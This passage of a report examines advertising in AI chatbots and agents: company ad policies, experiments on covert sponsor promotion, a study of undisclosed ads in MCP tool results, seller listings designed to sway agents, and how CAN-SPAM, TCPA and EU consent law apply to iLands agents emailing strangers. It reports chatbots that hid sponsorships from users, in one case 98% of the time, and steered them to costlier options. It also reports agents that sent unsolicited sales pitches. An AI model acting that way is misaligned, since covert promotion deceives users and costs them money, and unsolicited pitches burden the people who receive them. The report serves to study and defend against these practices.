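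The defence also works only if people think to use it. In the book experiment, only 22.3% of those who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, compared with 14.6% of those whose chatbot hid its aim.

### What ChatGPT and Claude promise

The large chatbot companies describe a much milder form of advertising than the one in these experiments. As of May 2026, according to Qiu and Mei, OpenAI showed advertisements to some users of ChatGPT's free version and of Go, a low-cost plan. The advertisements were labelled and appeared below the answer, and OpenAI stated that they did not influence the answer. Advertisers paid for views or clicks through an auction that also factored in each advertisement's relevance to the conversation. Personalised advertisements could draw on a user's past chats, so an advertisement separate from the answer could still use what the user had told the chatbot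 in confidence.

Microsoft likewise put ads below Copilot's answers. Google could also place ads above its AI search summaries and, in some countries, inside the summaries. Qiu and Mei knew of no public system with a disclosed auction for inserting sponsored material into the generated text itself.

Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertisements. The promise rules out sponsored links beside conversations, advertiser influence on answers, and unrequested third-party product placements. The company built a marketing campaign around this promise. University of Colorado Boulder's *Prompt response* (2026) describes one advertisement from the campaign, which carries the words "Ads are coming to A.I." followed by "But not to Claude."

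As Qiu and Mei summarise it, the promise bans product placement by third parties, so it doesn't clearly cover Anthropic promoting its own products, and GitHub's tips were mostly self-promotion of this kind. The promise also applies to the Claude chatbot, not to every service that another company builds on a Claude model, and the booking assistant that hid its sponsors 98% of the time ran on a Claude model.

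ChatGPT's arrangement is closest to the neutral chatbot in the book experiment, which had no clear effect on what people chose compared with the search page. It may be milder, because the experimental chatbot listed sponsored books first among its recommendations, while ChatGPT's advertisements come after the answer. The 61.2% figure is therefore a warning about what a company could do with a different instruction, and is weak evidence about ChatGPT as OpenAI describes it. But these descriptions come from the companies themselves, and users can't see a chatbot's instructions. Salvi and colleagues suggest independent audits of those instructions, and a strict separation between the part of a system that recommends products and the part that earns money from them.

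Public anger can also curb promotions. AdExchanger's *Can AI Chatbots Run Ads Without Losing Consumer Trust*, an undated article in the advertising trade press, reports that after a consumer backlash, ChatGPT dropped unpaid promotions that looked like advertisements. As with Copilot's tips, people disliked them even though no sponsor had paid for them. But people can only object to promotions they notice, so public pressure works much better against a visible box than against a slanted recommendation.

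### Advertising as a way to pay for free access

The best argument for advertising is that it lets people who can't afford a subscription use a good chatbot. Language models are expensive to run, and *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) argues that advertisements could help cover the expense, as they do for search engines, provided they don't deceive. Iyer, an advertising scholar at the University of Colorado Boulder, called advertisements "inevitable", citing the cost of building and training the models.

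Advertising can cover a chatbot's running costs and leave users better off without influencing its answers. Suppose someone has 60 conversations a month, each of which costs the company one cent to run and includes one advertisement. If advertisers pay $10 per thousand views, they cover the full 60 cents. At two seconds per advertisement, the user loses two minutes a month, worth $1 at $30 an hour. Anyone who values the chatbot at more than $1 a month still benefits.

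In reply, Wu and colleagues argue that a chatbot with advertisements is likely to be substantially less useful than one without, so free access is worth less than it appears. This argument is strong when advertisers pay to influence the answers. If a chatbot steered the same person just once to a flight that cost $300 more, the extra fare would have paid for about 40 years of conversations. The argument is much weaker when a labelled advertisement appears below an honest answer, because the user mainly loses a little attention.

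People who use a free version because they are short of money can least afford bad recommendations, so a subsidy from advertising can take money from some of the people it is meant to help. Most models in the flight experiment steered poorer customers toward the sponsored flight less often than richer ones. But when customers had asked for a different airline, Qwen 3 Next and Llama 4 Maverick, with reasoning switched on, brought up the sponsored flight more often if the customer seemed poor.

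Companies have a reason to limit this advertising, since customers who feel cheated may leave. That reason is weak when most customers don't notice the advertisements, and weakest for a company that needs money soon and can worry about its reputation later. Tang and colleagues propose tighter limits on advertising in conversations about subjects such as health. They also want users to be able to control advertisements from within the chat, as their participants tried to do.

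### From one reader to a group

In all of these experiments, one customer started a conversation with one chatbot. None tested an agent that joins a group uninvited, or one that a single member calls while everyone else reads along. Their percentages can't simply be applied to a group chat or a forum, because some of the differences would raise them and others would lower them.

A group may be better at spotting promotion. If each of five readers independently had a 22.3% chance of noticing the bias, at least one would notice about 72% of the time and could warn the others. The true figure would probably be lower, because people reading the same messages tend to miss the same things. It is also harder to tailor praise to five people with different tastes. But one member who accepts a recommendation can make it look sound to the rest, and a seller could use a second account to pose as that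 member.

An experiment could answer some of these questions by randomly assigning groups to a chatbot that recommends products neutrally, one that promotes a sponsor openly, or one that hides the promotion. It would need to record what each member chose and whether a warning from one member changed the others' minds. It should also measure how long members with no interest in buying anything spent reading the recommendations, a burden that doesn't arise when the customer is the only reader.

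Someone who uses a free chatbot alone sees advertisements in exchange for answers. If that person adds the chatbot to a group chat, the other members also see the advertisements, even though they may not want its help and may already pay for an ad-free chatbot.

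## Paid results that reach agents through their tools

The data that a tool returns can include paid promotions, so an agent can recommend a promoted product even when nobody has told its model to promote anything and the company behind the model sells no advertising. The advertiser then pays whoever runs the tool.

### A search for an air purifier

Suppose someone asks an agent to find a quiet air purifier for under $150. The agent runs in an app, which the Model Context Protocol (MCP) calls the client. The client has already asked each connected server for a list of its tools. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the search then goes like this:

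1. The model reads the names and descriptions of the tools and picks one, here a product search on an independent shopping server.
2. The model fills in the search words and the price limit, and the client sends them to the server.
3. The server returns three purifiers, each with a price, a noise rating and a link.
4. The client adds this list to the model's context, the text that the model reads before it answers.
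5. The model writes a recommendation for the user.

The first purifier on the list costs $140. Its link goes through the server's own web address to a retailer and adds a code. If the user buys, the code earns the operator 4%, or $5.60, but none of this is disclosed in the result.

| Fact | Server's operator | Agent | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| The link earns a commission | Knows | Doesn't know | Doesn't know |
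| Which retailer the link leads to | Knows | Finds out by opening it | Finds out by clicking |
| Whether the commission affected the order of the list | Knows | Doesn't know | Doesn't know |
| What the user wanted | Knows what the model put in the request | Knows | Knows |

The specification advises apps to let users refuse a tool call. That helps when a tool might delete a file, but here the promotion comes back with the answer, so the user could avoid it only by refusing a search they want.

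The commission may do no harm, but the user can't tell whether it affected the ranking. If the operator ranked the purifiers on merit and then added the code, the user gets good advice and the retailer pays for it. But if a $110 model from a shop with no affiliate programme would have served just as well, and the operator moved it down the list, the user loses $30 so that the operator can earn $5.60.

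The operator also has an easier job than someone who emails strangers, because every request comes from an agent whose user wants something. If each search costs a tenth of a cent to answer, one sale in 5,600 searches covers the cost.

A label in the result might not help. If the server had put "[Sponsored]" before the first purifier, the model could have repeated, reworded or dropped the label. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, models told to favour a sponsor often did not mention the sponsorship. Nobody has yet measured how often models pass on a label from an MCP server when they have no such instruction.

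When the model fills in the request, it also sends the server information from the conversation, which might include the user's city or the fact that the purifier is for a child with asthma.

### How the researchers found the ads

Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues looked for MCP servers using published code, security certificates for web addresses, directory listings, and settings files that users had posted on GitHub. They also searched for advertising networks that serve agents and confirmed 173. In total, they found 332,130 endpoints, which are the web addresses of remote servers.

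On November 12, 2026, the researchers tried to connect to all of the servers without a password, and 101,363 accepted the connection. They then called only tools that appeared to be read-only, since an unknown tool might send a message or charge somebody. A language model wrote a suitable query for each tool. They got usable results from 79,892 servers.

Keywords alone would have produced many false alarms. "Ad" matches Active Directory, a Microsoft product for managing user accounts, and "sponsor" matches clinical trials. The researchers therefore had language models classify the candidates, and counted a server only when two of them agreed. They found evidence of advertising in 579 servers, or 0.57% of the open endpoints. Of these, 495 showed it in their descriptions and 226 in the results they returned, including 142 that showed it in both. The remaining 84 of those 226 servers showed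 it only in their results.

Other MCP servers are packages that users download and run on their own computers. The researchers read the code of 122,656 packages without running it and found that 52 (0.04%) put ads in their results. Another 18 would do so if the person who installed them supplied an affiliate code.

These figures are lower bounds. A further 159,724 endpoints required credentials, so the researchers could not check them for ads. The researchers sent their queries from one location on a few dates, and other queries might have returned more ads. They also connected with an opening handshake that the July 2026 version of the standard had retired, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. About 71,000 endpoints neither accepted the connection nor required credentials. Many were probably offline, but some may have stopped supporting the old handshake.

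The 0.57% is also a share of servers, so it doesn't measure how often users see ads. Most MCP servers have nothing to do with shopping, and one popular shopping server could deliver more ads than hundreds of obscure ones. Somebody who uses an agent to book hotels may see ads far more often than the figure suggests. An affiliate code shows that somebody could be paid, but it doesn't prove that anyone was.

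### Operators who place their own ads

Only ten servers mentioned any of the 173 advertising networks in their descriptions, which suggests that a few networks do not supply most of the ads in MCP results. Persuading a few networks to use clear labels would therefore probably solve less of the problem than it would on the web, where an advertising network or search engine often places the ads and labels them all in the same way.

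Operators mostly place the ads themselves. After removing duplicates, Pouryousef and colleagues attributed 54% of the ads to the server's operator and 4% to outside services or content, but couldn't attribute the other 42%. The operator's share may be too high or too low, because a redirect on the operator's own site is easy to recognise while an ad from a network may leave no trace. The evidence is stronger for packages, where operators were responsible in 49 of 52 cases. The other three, all from the developer ForgeMesh, showed a sponsored card from a network called Lulu.

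Most of these ads are affiliate links like the one on the purifier. The researchers found that operators added affiliate links on 97 servers and sponsored items on nine. Sponsored items are more intrusive, because the operator adds an item that might not otherwise have been in the results or moves it up the list.

The ads also changed with the query. The researchers tested 171 tools with two queries on each of two topics. The first query was plain, and for most tools the second added an intention to buy, as in "buy air purifiers online". They repeated all four queries five times, 15 minutes apart, and measured the overlap between two responses by dividing the number of ads they shared by the number of distinct ads across both. Two responses with four ads each, three of them shared, would score 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6.

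Repeating a query gave an average score of 0.94. The average fell by 0.42 when the topic changed and by 0.40 when only the intention changed. Changing the topic had no effect on the ads of 45% of the tools, but 29% replaced nearly all of theirs.

This doesn't show that operators target their ads. A server that adds its affiliate code to every product will return different links whenever it returns different products, as any search tool should. Someone who asks to buy a purifier may simply get more shop results than someone who asks about purifiers in general.

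### What the labels leave out

The researchers drew on EU and US guidance to check 6,499 ads for five kinds of disclosure. The middle column shows how each kind might look for the purifier.

| Disclosure | Example | Share of ads |
|---|---|---|
| A sponsored label | "Sponsored" | 9.3% |
| The advertiser's name | The name of the retailer | 30.0% |
| The reason for choosing this ad | "Shown because you searched for purifiers" | 5.5% |
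| The commercial relationship | "We earn a commission if you buy" | 28.7% |
| Separation from ordinary results | A separate list of paid items | 6.5% |

On average, an ad had 0.8 of the five. No ad had all five, only four ads had four, and 42.2% had none. The percentages are shares of ads, and the average server returned 29 ads, so a few servers with long lists of links could strongly affect the totals.

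The 9.3% needs careful reading because many of the ads were ordinary search results with a commission attached, and calling those "sponsored" would be slightly misleading. The 42.2% is more worrying because those ads had no disclosure of any kind. However, the true share of paid items with a label could be even lower, because the researchers counted an item as an ad only if it showed some sign of payment. If a manufacturer had paid the operator a flat fee for first place and the operator had added neither a label nor a tracking code, the item would have counted as an ordinary result.

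Some servers disclosed ads in a structured field, a named part of the result such as "sponsored: true" that software can read without interpreting prose. Those ads averaged three of the five disclosures, compared with 1.17 for ads with a marker in the text. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers counted, since a structured field automatically labels an ad and sets it apart.

Each tool used the same form of disclosure for every query. Labels were more common in responses to shopping queries (16.4%) than to general ones (7.6%), but only because different tools returned ads for the two types of query. An operator who labels ads seems to do so once, when writing the software, so one change should fix a tool's labels for every later user.

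### Links that bypass blocklists

64.9% of the ad links hid their destination, which makes it harder for an agent to recognize a paid link from its address. Most of these were redirects on the operator's own site, with addresses like "operator.com/go/abc123". The rest belonged to affiliate networks and had no readable destination. An agent has to open such a link to learn which shop it is recommending, without the tracking protections a browser can offer.

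EasyList, a widely used list of advertising addresses for browsers to block, matched only 292 of the 6,499 ad links, or 4.5%. Such blocklists work well when ads come from a company that does little except advertise. But nearly half of these links started on the operator's own site, and many others led straight to a retailer, with an affiliate code at the end of the address. Blocking them by site would mean blocking the operator's whole shopping server or the retailer's whole shop.

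### A label that the client displays

Pouryousef and colleagues propose a standard label for each paid item in the structured part of an MCP result. The label would mark the item as sponsored and list the advertiser, the reason for the selection, the commercial relationship, and the link's destination. The client would show the label next to the item regardless of what the model wrote. ChatGPT's own ads similarly appear outside the generated answer.

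The label for paid results belongs in MCP. There are too many operators to persuade one network at a time, but they all use MCP. The protocol already lets a server mark content as meant for the user, the model or both, but it has no standard way to mark content as paid.

Displaying the label is difficult because a chatbot rarely copies out a list of results. It might write that one purifier is quieter than the others, using all three entries but linking to none. If the answer includes the link, the client can match it to the label. Otherwise the client has to guess which item a sentence refers to, or list every paid item the model read, including those it rejected. Listing them all is more reliable but would add clutter.

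The label also appears only in the client of the person who asked. If the agent posts its recommendation in a group chat or forum, the other members see only the text of the post. The label protects them only if the client adds it to the post itself, in words people can read. GitHub's tips also had a marker, but it was in a hidden comment that only software would find.

Adoption may take a while. Engineers from GitHub and OpenAI lead a group that is considering changes to the Model Context Protocol's (MCP's) annotations, the hints that a server gives about its tools. In April 2026, the group's charter still left open whether tool responses should have annotations too. None of the accepted or final proposals on the MCP site concerns advertising. An operator could start sooner with a custom field, but most clients ignore fields they don't recognise.

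### Why an operator would admit to an ad

The client can only show what the operator declares. In a post on the limits of annotations, the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) warned that "an untrusted server can lie" and advised against relying on hints where a guarantee is needed.

Operators have a financial reason not to label paid results. Pouryousef and colleagues cite two experiments, one of them in *Advertising to Agents* (2026), in which agents were less likely to choose an item with a "Sponsored" label. Suppose 1,000 searches lead to ten purifier sales, which earn the operator $56 in total, and a label would prevent three of those sales. Labeling would then cost the operator $16.80, while a competitor that left the label off would keep the full $56.

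The largest AI companies' directories make it even riskier for operators to be honest about paid results. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* state that plugins "must not serve advertisements", and Anthropic excludes software with ads, sponsored content or paid product placements unless it has given written permission. An operator who labels an ad in one of these directories therefore gives reviewers a reason to remove the server. Neither rule mentions affiliate links, so an operator may also believe in good faith that they are allowed. A directory that accepted declared affiliate links and removed servers for undeclared ones would give operators a better reason to disclose them. This policy would not cover servers that users add by typing in an address.

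An operator might hide that a result is paid, but hardly anyone would falsely label an ordinary result as an ad. A client can therefore believe an ad label even from a server it knows nothing about. It should not treat a missing label as evidence that nobody paid, or show users a "not sponsored" badge on the operator's word.

Audits could catch some of the undeclared ads. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest comparing an operator's declarations with the links in the same result. In their data, links that led directly to a shop and carried an affiliate code made up about 21% of the ad links, and affiliate-network addresses with no readable destination made up another 24%. An auditor could therefore recognise around 45% of the ad links as commercial without opening them, roughly ten times the share that EasyList matched.

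Redirects on the operator's own site are harder to interpret, because some websites use them only to count clicks. Opening a link would show where it leads but could also register a click that an advertiser pays for, so the researchers opened none. An auditor would probably need the affiliate networks to cooperate. A flat fee for first place would not show up in the link at all. Audits are therefore better at catching the mildest practice, a commission on a result that might have appeared anyway, than at catching payments that change what the agent recommends.

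A client can also identify paid results without a declaration when they carry visible signs of payment. *Position* (2026), a paper on how companies shape web content so that chatbots will cite it, proposes that chatbots label an answer when its sources contain affiliate codes or sponsorship tags. It warns that too many labels can backfire, and suggests telling users that a commercial link doesn't make the information wrong. The proposal concerns web pages, but a client could apply the same test to tool results without waiting for operators to change anything. Operators' declarations would then matter mainly for links the client can't read.

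### Listings that sellers write

Some tools search marketplaces, where sellers write the text that the agent reads. A seller can influence the agent through the listing without paying the tool's operator or an advertising network.

Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, examined the listing rules of 15 platforms for products, jobs and holiday rentals, including Amazon, LinkedIn and Airbnb. Every platform required sellers to describe their own offers truthfully, but none had a rule to protect AI agents from listings designed to manipulate them. The closest rules ban tricks that sellers use to rise in a platform's own search results, such as hidden text and irrelevant keywords. A language model first read the policies and two of the researchers spot-checked its work, so they could have missed a relevant clause.

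Davidson and colleagues recommend an explicit ban. They accept that platforms couldn't check every listing, but think spot checks might deter some sellers and a written rule would at least make the seller responsible. The proposed MCP label wouldn't cover these listings, because the seller hasn't paid anyone for the influence.

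## Laws on who may send a commercial message

A marketplace's rules bind only its own sellers, but laws can apply to anyone who writes to strangers. An opt-out law allows a first sales message and requires the sender to stop if the recipient objects. An opt-in law requires consent before the first message. The United States uses opt-out for email and opt-in for many automated phone calls, while the European Union requires consent for most marketing email to individuals.

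Opt-out rules burden recipients more as the number of senders grows. If 1,000 businesses each email the same person once and stop when told to, that person receives 1,000 lawful emails and has to send 1,000 refusals. The main argument for opt-out is that a new business needs some way to find customers, and a few recipients are glad to hear from it. When Congress chose this approach in 2003, it praised email's potential for "frictionless commerce" in its findings. Writing to strangers individually still took some effort then, which limited how many businesses did it.

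### What the CAN-SPAM Act requires

The main US law on commercial email is the CAN-SPAM Act (*Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing*, United States Code, 2022). An email is commercial under the Act if its primary purpose is to advertise or promote a commercial product or service. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, explains in its guide for businesses that the rules also apply to single emails and to emails between companies, so a tailored email can fall under the Act without proof that it was sent in bulk.

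An email's primary purpose depends partly on where the promotion appears. In one of the FTC's examples, a company confirms an order of widgets and mentions its new mini-widgets in the last line. That email is probably not commercial, but it would be if the promotion came first and the confirmation last. This test probably exempts most emails in which an invited agent adds a promotion at the bottom. For example, if GitHub emailed a pull request to a project's followers with a Copilot tip at the end, the email would be mainly about the code.

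Three terms determine who is responsible for a message. A person *initiates* a message by originating or transmitting it, or by procuring someone else to do so, and several people can initiate the same message. A person *procures* a message by intentionally paying or inducing someone else to initiate it on their behalf. The *sender* is an initiator whose product, service or website the message promotes. If a shop hires a marketing firm to send its advertisements, both are initiators, but only the shop is the sender. A company that only carries the message, such as an email provider, is exempt if someone else chose the recipients.

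Initiators must use accurate header information (the details of where a message came from) and honest subject lines. A commercial email must also make clear that it is a solicitation, give the sender's postal address and explain how to opt out. The opt-out method must work for at least 30 days, and the sender must honour a request within ten business days. The sender can't charge for opting out or ask for any personal details beyond an email address.

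| Who can sue | Maximum per unlawful email | Usual limit on the total |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | $53,088 | None |
| State attorney general | $250 | $2 million |
| Internet access provider | $25, or $100 for false headers | $1 million |
| Recipient | Cannot sue under the Act | Not applicable |

The limits on damages for states and providers don't apply to false headers, and courts can triple their awards for deliberate violations. A state seeking damages usually has to prove that the defendant knew about the conduct or that the circumstances made it obvious. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Report as Spam?* (2025) says only government bodies can enforce the law, but providers also have a narrow right to sue. In *Gordon v. Virtumundo* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, required a provider to show real harm of the kind that network operators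 suffer. The Mastodon administrators who heard from iLands agents would probably need to show more than annoyance.

The FTC's maximum penalty is so high that even rare enforcement could matter. If the FTC collected it for one in every 640,000 unlawful emails, senders would pay an average of about 8.3 cents per unlawful email, the value of ten seconds of a reader's time. But senders can avoid this risk by adding an address and an opt-out link, which costs them almost nothing and saves readers no time.

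Some state laws give recipients more power. The federal Act overrides state rules on commercial email except where they prohibit falsity or deception, so California's rules against deceptive email still apply. Crowell & Moring reviewed more than 20 complaints, filed over 15 months, in which recipients sought $1,000 per email. The recipients argue that a company is liable for an unlawful email if it benefits from it, even if it neither sent the email nor meant to deceive anyone. A defendant with careful procedures for preventing violations may be able to reduce the damages to $100 per email. An agent that uses an invented human identity could expose its principal to such a suit, but an honest email that only lacks a postal address probably wouldn't.

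### One iLands email under the Act

JayJay, the maker of DB Pro, printed the email in which the iLands agent Razzlo offered a research brief. The table assumes that US law applies to the email.

| Question | Razzlo's email |
|---|---|
| Is it commercial? | Yes. Its purpose is to sell a $20 brief. |
| Are the sender details accurate? | Probably. It ends "Sent by an AI agent on iLands." |
| Is it clearly a solicitation? | Probably. It lists what the buyer would get and the price. |
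| Does it explain how to opt out? | Not in the text JayJay printed. |
| Does it give a postal address? | Not in the text JayJay printed. |

JayJay may have left out a footer. But iLands added an unsubscribe link only in September, after recipients complained, so if Razzlo wrote before then, the original probably had no opt-out either. A promise of "no follow-up spam" isn't a substitute for an opt-out, because the recipient needs a way to refuse. The journalist Ernie Smith, who received similar emails, complained that iLands' approach did not respect CAN-SPAM. He may well be right, although the Act does allow unsolicited emails.

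Small changes to an email can take it outside the Act. Organ's agent, which also wrote to JayJay, asked whether DB Pro's 40% discount was doing "pricing work" or making up for weak distribution. The email named Organ's website, but under the Act that doesn't make an email commercial if its primary purpose is something else. JayJay took it as an offer of marketing help, and a court might agree. Still, an agent that asks a question first and makes its offer only after a reply has a much better defence than Razzlo.

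Emails that mix a sales pitch with other content are also hard to classify as commercial. According to Tedium, the pitch from Leo Ashford, another iLands agent, had the subject line "Your 404 page repeats a myth I busted (receipts inside)". The email did contain that correction, so the subject line wasn't false, but it didn't indicate that the email also contained a sales pitch. A plain request for a donation is even harder to classify as commercial, because it may not promote any product or service.

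The Act also punishes already unlawful emails more severely if the sender automatically collected addresses from a website that had posted a notice against sharing them for email, or automatically registered multiple email accounts. iLands agents can have their own addresses, so a prosecutor could argue that creating thousands of these addresses counts as automatic registration. iLands could answer that giving out addresses on its own domain isn't registering for accounts.

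### The platform, the agent's owner or both

The Act places duties on persons, and an AI agent isn't a legal person. Responsibility for Razzlo's email must therefore fall on iLands, the user who created Razzlo (its owner), or both.

Razzlo's owner is clearly an initiator if he or she told Razzlo to find customers by email. Someone who uses a program to send an email has originated it, even if the program chose the words. Valdris, the agent with the Dungeons & Dragons adventure, may be such a case if Codega is right about its user's instructions. An owner who only gave an agent a name and a personality has a better defence, having neither written the email nor intended anyone to send it.

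iLands' founder, Kaixin Tang, denied that the platform had directed the emails. That would help iLands against a claim of procuring them, which requires intention, but less against a claim that it originated or transmitted them. The most useful precedent is *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power, a rival website, got its users to invite their Facebook friends to a promotional event, and Facebook's software automatically emailed the invitations. The Ninth Circuit held that Power, its users and Facebook had all initiated the emails, because each had done more than carry them.

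On that reasoning, iLands is probably an initiator. It ran the agents and let them use email, and it can't easily claim the exemption for carriers, because no other person seems to have chosen the recipients. The precedent is an imperfect match because Facebook was the plaintiff, and the court was deciding whether a "from" line that named Facebook was accurate, not whether Facebook should pay. iLands could also argue that an agent's choices count as its owner's, which would make the company more like an ordinary email provider.

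Token balances raise the question of inducement. In a lawsuit that began in 2010, Facebook alleged that a manager at MaxBounty, an advertising company, had offered a marketer $30,000 to keep making deceptive Facebook pages. In a September order in *Facebook, Inc. v. MaxBounty, Inc.* (2011), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this and related allegations as enough for a claim of procurement to proceed. An agent that needs sales to keep running has a similar incentive, but "procure" means inducing another person, and the agent is a program. That may not help iLands, since a court that treats the agent as a mere program could conclude that iLands sent the email itself.

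The sender's identity is less clear because it depends on whose service Razzlo was selling. Koebler reports that people could in theory make money from their agents. The seller appears to be Razzlo's owner if the owner could withdraw the $20, or iLands if the money could only buy more computing from the company.

How much an opt-out achieves depends on who counts as the sender. If iLands is the sender, one request to stop all marketing binds every agent on the platform. If each owner is a separate sender, a recipient might have to opt out thousands of times. The FTC lets several marketers promoted in one email designate one of them as the sender, provided that marketer is named in the "from" line and is promoting something of its own. iLands could try to become the designated sender for all its agents, so that recipients would only have to opt out with one company.

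iLands and an owner who asked for sales would most likely both be responsible, and iLands alone would be if nobody asked. This is a prediction because, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, few US laws or court decisions explicitly mention AI agents.

### California's rule against blaming the AI

Under a California law in force since January 1, 2026, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed somebody can't defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025) records the passage of the law, which began as a bill called AB 316. The law's wording could cover iLands, an agent's owner and the company that made the underlying model.

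In its launch announcement, iLands described its agents as "free from constant oversight" and able to accept or reject assignments. In a California lawsuit over harm from an agent's emails, that independence would not in itself be a defence.

The law doesn't make anyone automatically liable, however. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants can dispute causation and foreseeability, or present evidence that someone else was at fault. iLands would struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee sales emails, because it gave its agents email and a reason to sell. An owner who never mentioned sales could make that argument more easily and could also blame iLands.

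A recipient would still need a valid claim, and a court may not award compensation for a few seconds spent deleting an email. AB 316's author gives much more serious examples in the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), including chatbots that encouraged children to harm themselves. AB 316 is also a state law, so it wouldn't necessarily control the defences in a federal CAN-SPAM case.

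A similar question arises when an agent makes a sale. Baker McKenzie points to a 2000 federal law under which a contract made by an "electronic agent" can be valid if the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person it would bind. If JayJay had accepted Razzlo's offer, he might have had an enforceable contract for the research, but a court would have had to decide whether the other party was the owner or iLands.

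### Whether posts and chats count as email

The CAN-SPAM Act defines an email as a message sent to a "unique electronic mail address". It describes an address as a destination "commonly expressed" as a user name and an internet domain, such as name@example.com. Some courts have relied on the word "commonly" to apply the Act to messages that never leave a social network.

MaxBounty's marketers allegedly made Facebook pages that promised gifts such as an iPad to people who invited all their friends. Depending on each user's settings, the resulting messages could appear on a profile's "wall" or in friends' news feeds, Facebook inboxes or ordinary email. MaxBounty argued that the messages were not email under the CAN-SPAM Act. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in *Facebook, Inc. v. MaxBounty, Inc.* (March 2011). Two earlier cases had applied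 the Act to inbox messages on the social network MySpace. The judge reasoned that Facebook, like MySpace, had to route its messages, and that Congress had wanted to protect communication systems from overload.

The lawyer Balasubramani (2011), in *N.D. Cal.: Facebook Posts are Electronic Mail Messages, Subject to CAN-SPAM*, objected that this reading had no obvious limit and might extend to blog comments and tweets. He also doubted that duties written for email could apply sensibly to a wall post. In an earlier Utah case, the court noted that a state requirement to put "ADV" in the subject line of advertising emails would be meaningless for pop-up advertisements, which have no subject line.

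His objection is convincing for public posts. A forum thread doesn't belong to one user, as a wall does, and it has no single recipient who could opt out. But some messages on a platform are almost the same as email. A private message goes to one person's inbox, and AkiraBot's pitches through contact forms presumably often reached a business owner by email. It would be odd to exempt these messages only because the sender used a form or an app.

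MaxBounty is also a weak precedent, because the judge decided only whether Facebook's claim could proceed and assumed its allegations were true. Even so, *CAN-SPAM Held to Apply to Social Media Messaging*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, warned that the reasoning might cover a single post on a friend's wall promoting a home business.

Later cases have not settled how far the definition of email extends. In 2012, Washington State reached a settlement with the marketing company Adscend Media over similar Facebook schemes. According to Winston & Strawn's *Marketing Company Agrees to Stop Spamming Facebook Users* (2012), the settlement defined commercial electronic messages to include posts on walls and in news feeds. But a settlement binds only the parties to it. In the *Power Ventures* case, Facebook's CAN-SPAM claim failed because the messages weren't materially misleading, so the outcome didn't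 depend on the definition of email.

It is therefore unclear whether the Act covers an advertisement that an agent posts in a group chat. The Act is more likely to apply if the chat service delivers a copy to each member's inbox than if members open a shared page. If the service also emails the post to members, those copies are certainly email, and *Power Ventures* suggests that both the poster and the service could be initiators. Whether the copies are commercial would still depend on their primary purpose.

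### Calls and texts

US law is stricter about phones. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) generally prohibits using an autodialler or an artificial or prerecorded voice to call a mobile phone without the consent of the person called. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, requires that consent to be in writing for marketing calls. Recipients can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. The CAN-SPAM Act leaves these rules in place. It also required the FCC to let mobile subscribers avoid commercial messages sent directly to their devices without their authorisation.

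In February 2024, shortly after New Hampshire voters received calls that faked President Biden's voice, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the TCPA. An agent that phones a stranger with a synthetic voice to sell research therefore needs that person's consent before calling, even if it tailors every sentence. If 40 iLands agents had phoned Jeff Sebo with synthetic voices and without his consent, instead of emailing him, he could have sought $500 per call, or $20,000 in total.

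Texts have no voice, so the rule applies to them only if the sender uses an autodialler. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), which concerned login alerts texted to a man who had no Facebook account, the Supreme Court unanimously held that an autodialler must use a random or sequential number generator to store or produce the numbers it calls. This definition fits the machines of 1991, which called numbers indiscriminately. Facebook had sent its alerts to specific numbers linked to accounts, so its system did not qualify. An AI agent that finds somebody's number on a website and writes that person an individual text would probably not be using an autodialler either.

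The national Do Not Call Registry partly fills this gap. People who have registered their home or mobile numbers can sue if they receive more than one telephone solicitation from the same company within 12 months. This would again raise the question of whether messages from different iLands agents come from the same company.

In June 2025, the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that trial courts in private lawsuits don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the TCPA, although they should give it appropriate respect. By the end of 2025, trial judges disagreed about whether a text is a "call" under the provision that lets people sue over do-not-call violations. Under *McLaughlin*, a judge could also reject the FCC's ruling on AI voices, but that would be difficult to justify because a software-generated voice is artificial in the ordinary sense. In late 2026,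 an agent's principal therefore faces a much greater legal risk from synthetic calls than from individually chosen texts.

### Consent under European law

In the European Union, the main rule on unsolicited marketing is Article 13 of the 2002 ePrivacy Directive. It requires individuals' prior consent for direct marketing by email or by automated calling systems that work without human intervention. Each member state implements the directive in its own law. A long attempt to replace it with a single EU regulation ended in 2025, when the European Commission withdrew its proposal.

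The directive defines email as any text, voice, sound or image message that is sent over a public communications network and can be stored until the recipient collects it. A private message in a chat app fits this definition without the strained reading that US law requires. Article 13 also prohibits marketing emails that conceal the sender's identity or lack a valid address where recipients can ask the sender to stop.

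A business may email existing customers about its own similar products if it gives them an easy way to refuse, both when it collects their addresses and in every message. In the *Inteligo Media* case (2025), the EU's Court of Justice allowed a publisher to rely on this exception for people with free accounts, because the accounts promoted a paid subscription. A company with a free chatbot might try the same argument to promote a paid version to its users. The exception wouldn't help Razzlo, which had no earlier relationship with JayJay.

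Razzlo's email would therefore have been unlawful if it had gone to a private individual in the EU, even with a postal address and an unsubscribe link. The rules on emailing companies vary more, because the directive leaves their protection to the member states. Germany generally requires consent to email companies too. This protects businesses from unwanted pitches, but it also prevents a human freelancer from emailing one carefully chosen company to offer their services.

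### Advertisements among private messages

The EU's Court of Justice went further in *StWL v. eprimo* (2021), a dispute between two German electricity suppliers. An advertising agency had placed eprimo's advertisements in the inboxes of people who used T-Online's free email service. The advertisements appeared in the list of emails, on a grey background and marked "Anzeige" (advertisement). Users could delete them but couldn't reply to them or forward them, because they were not emails.

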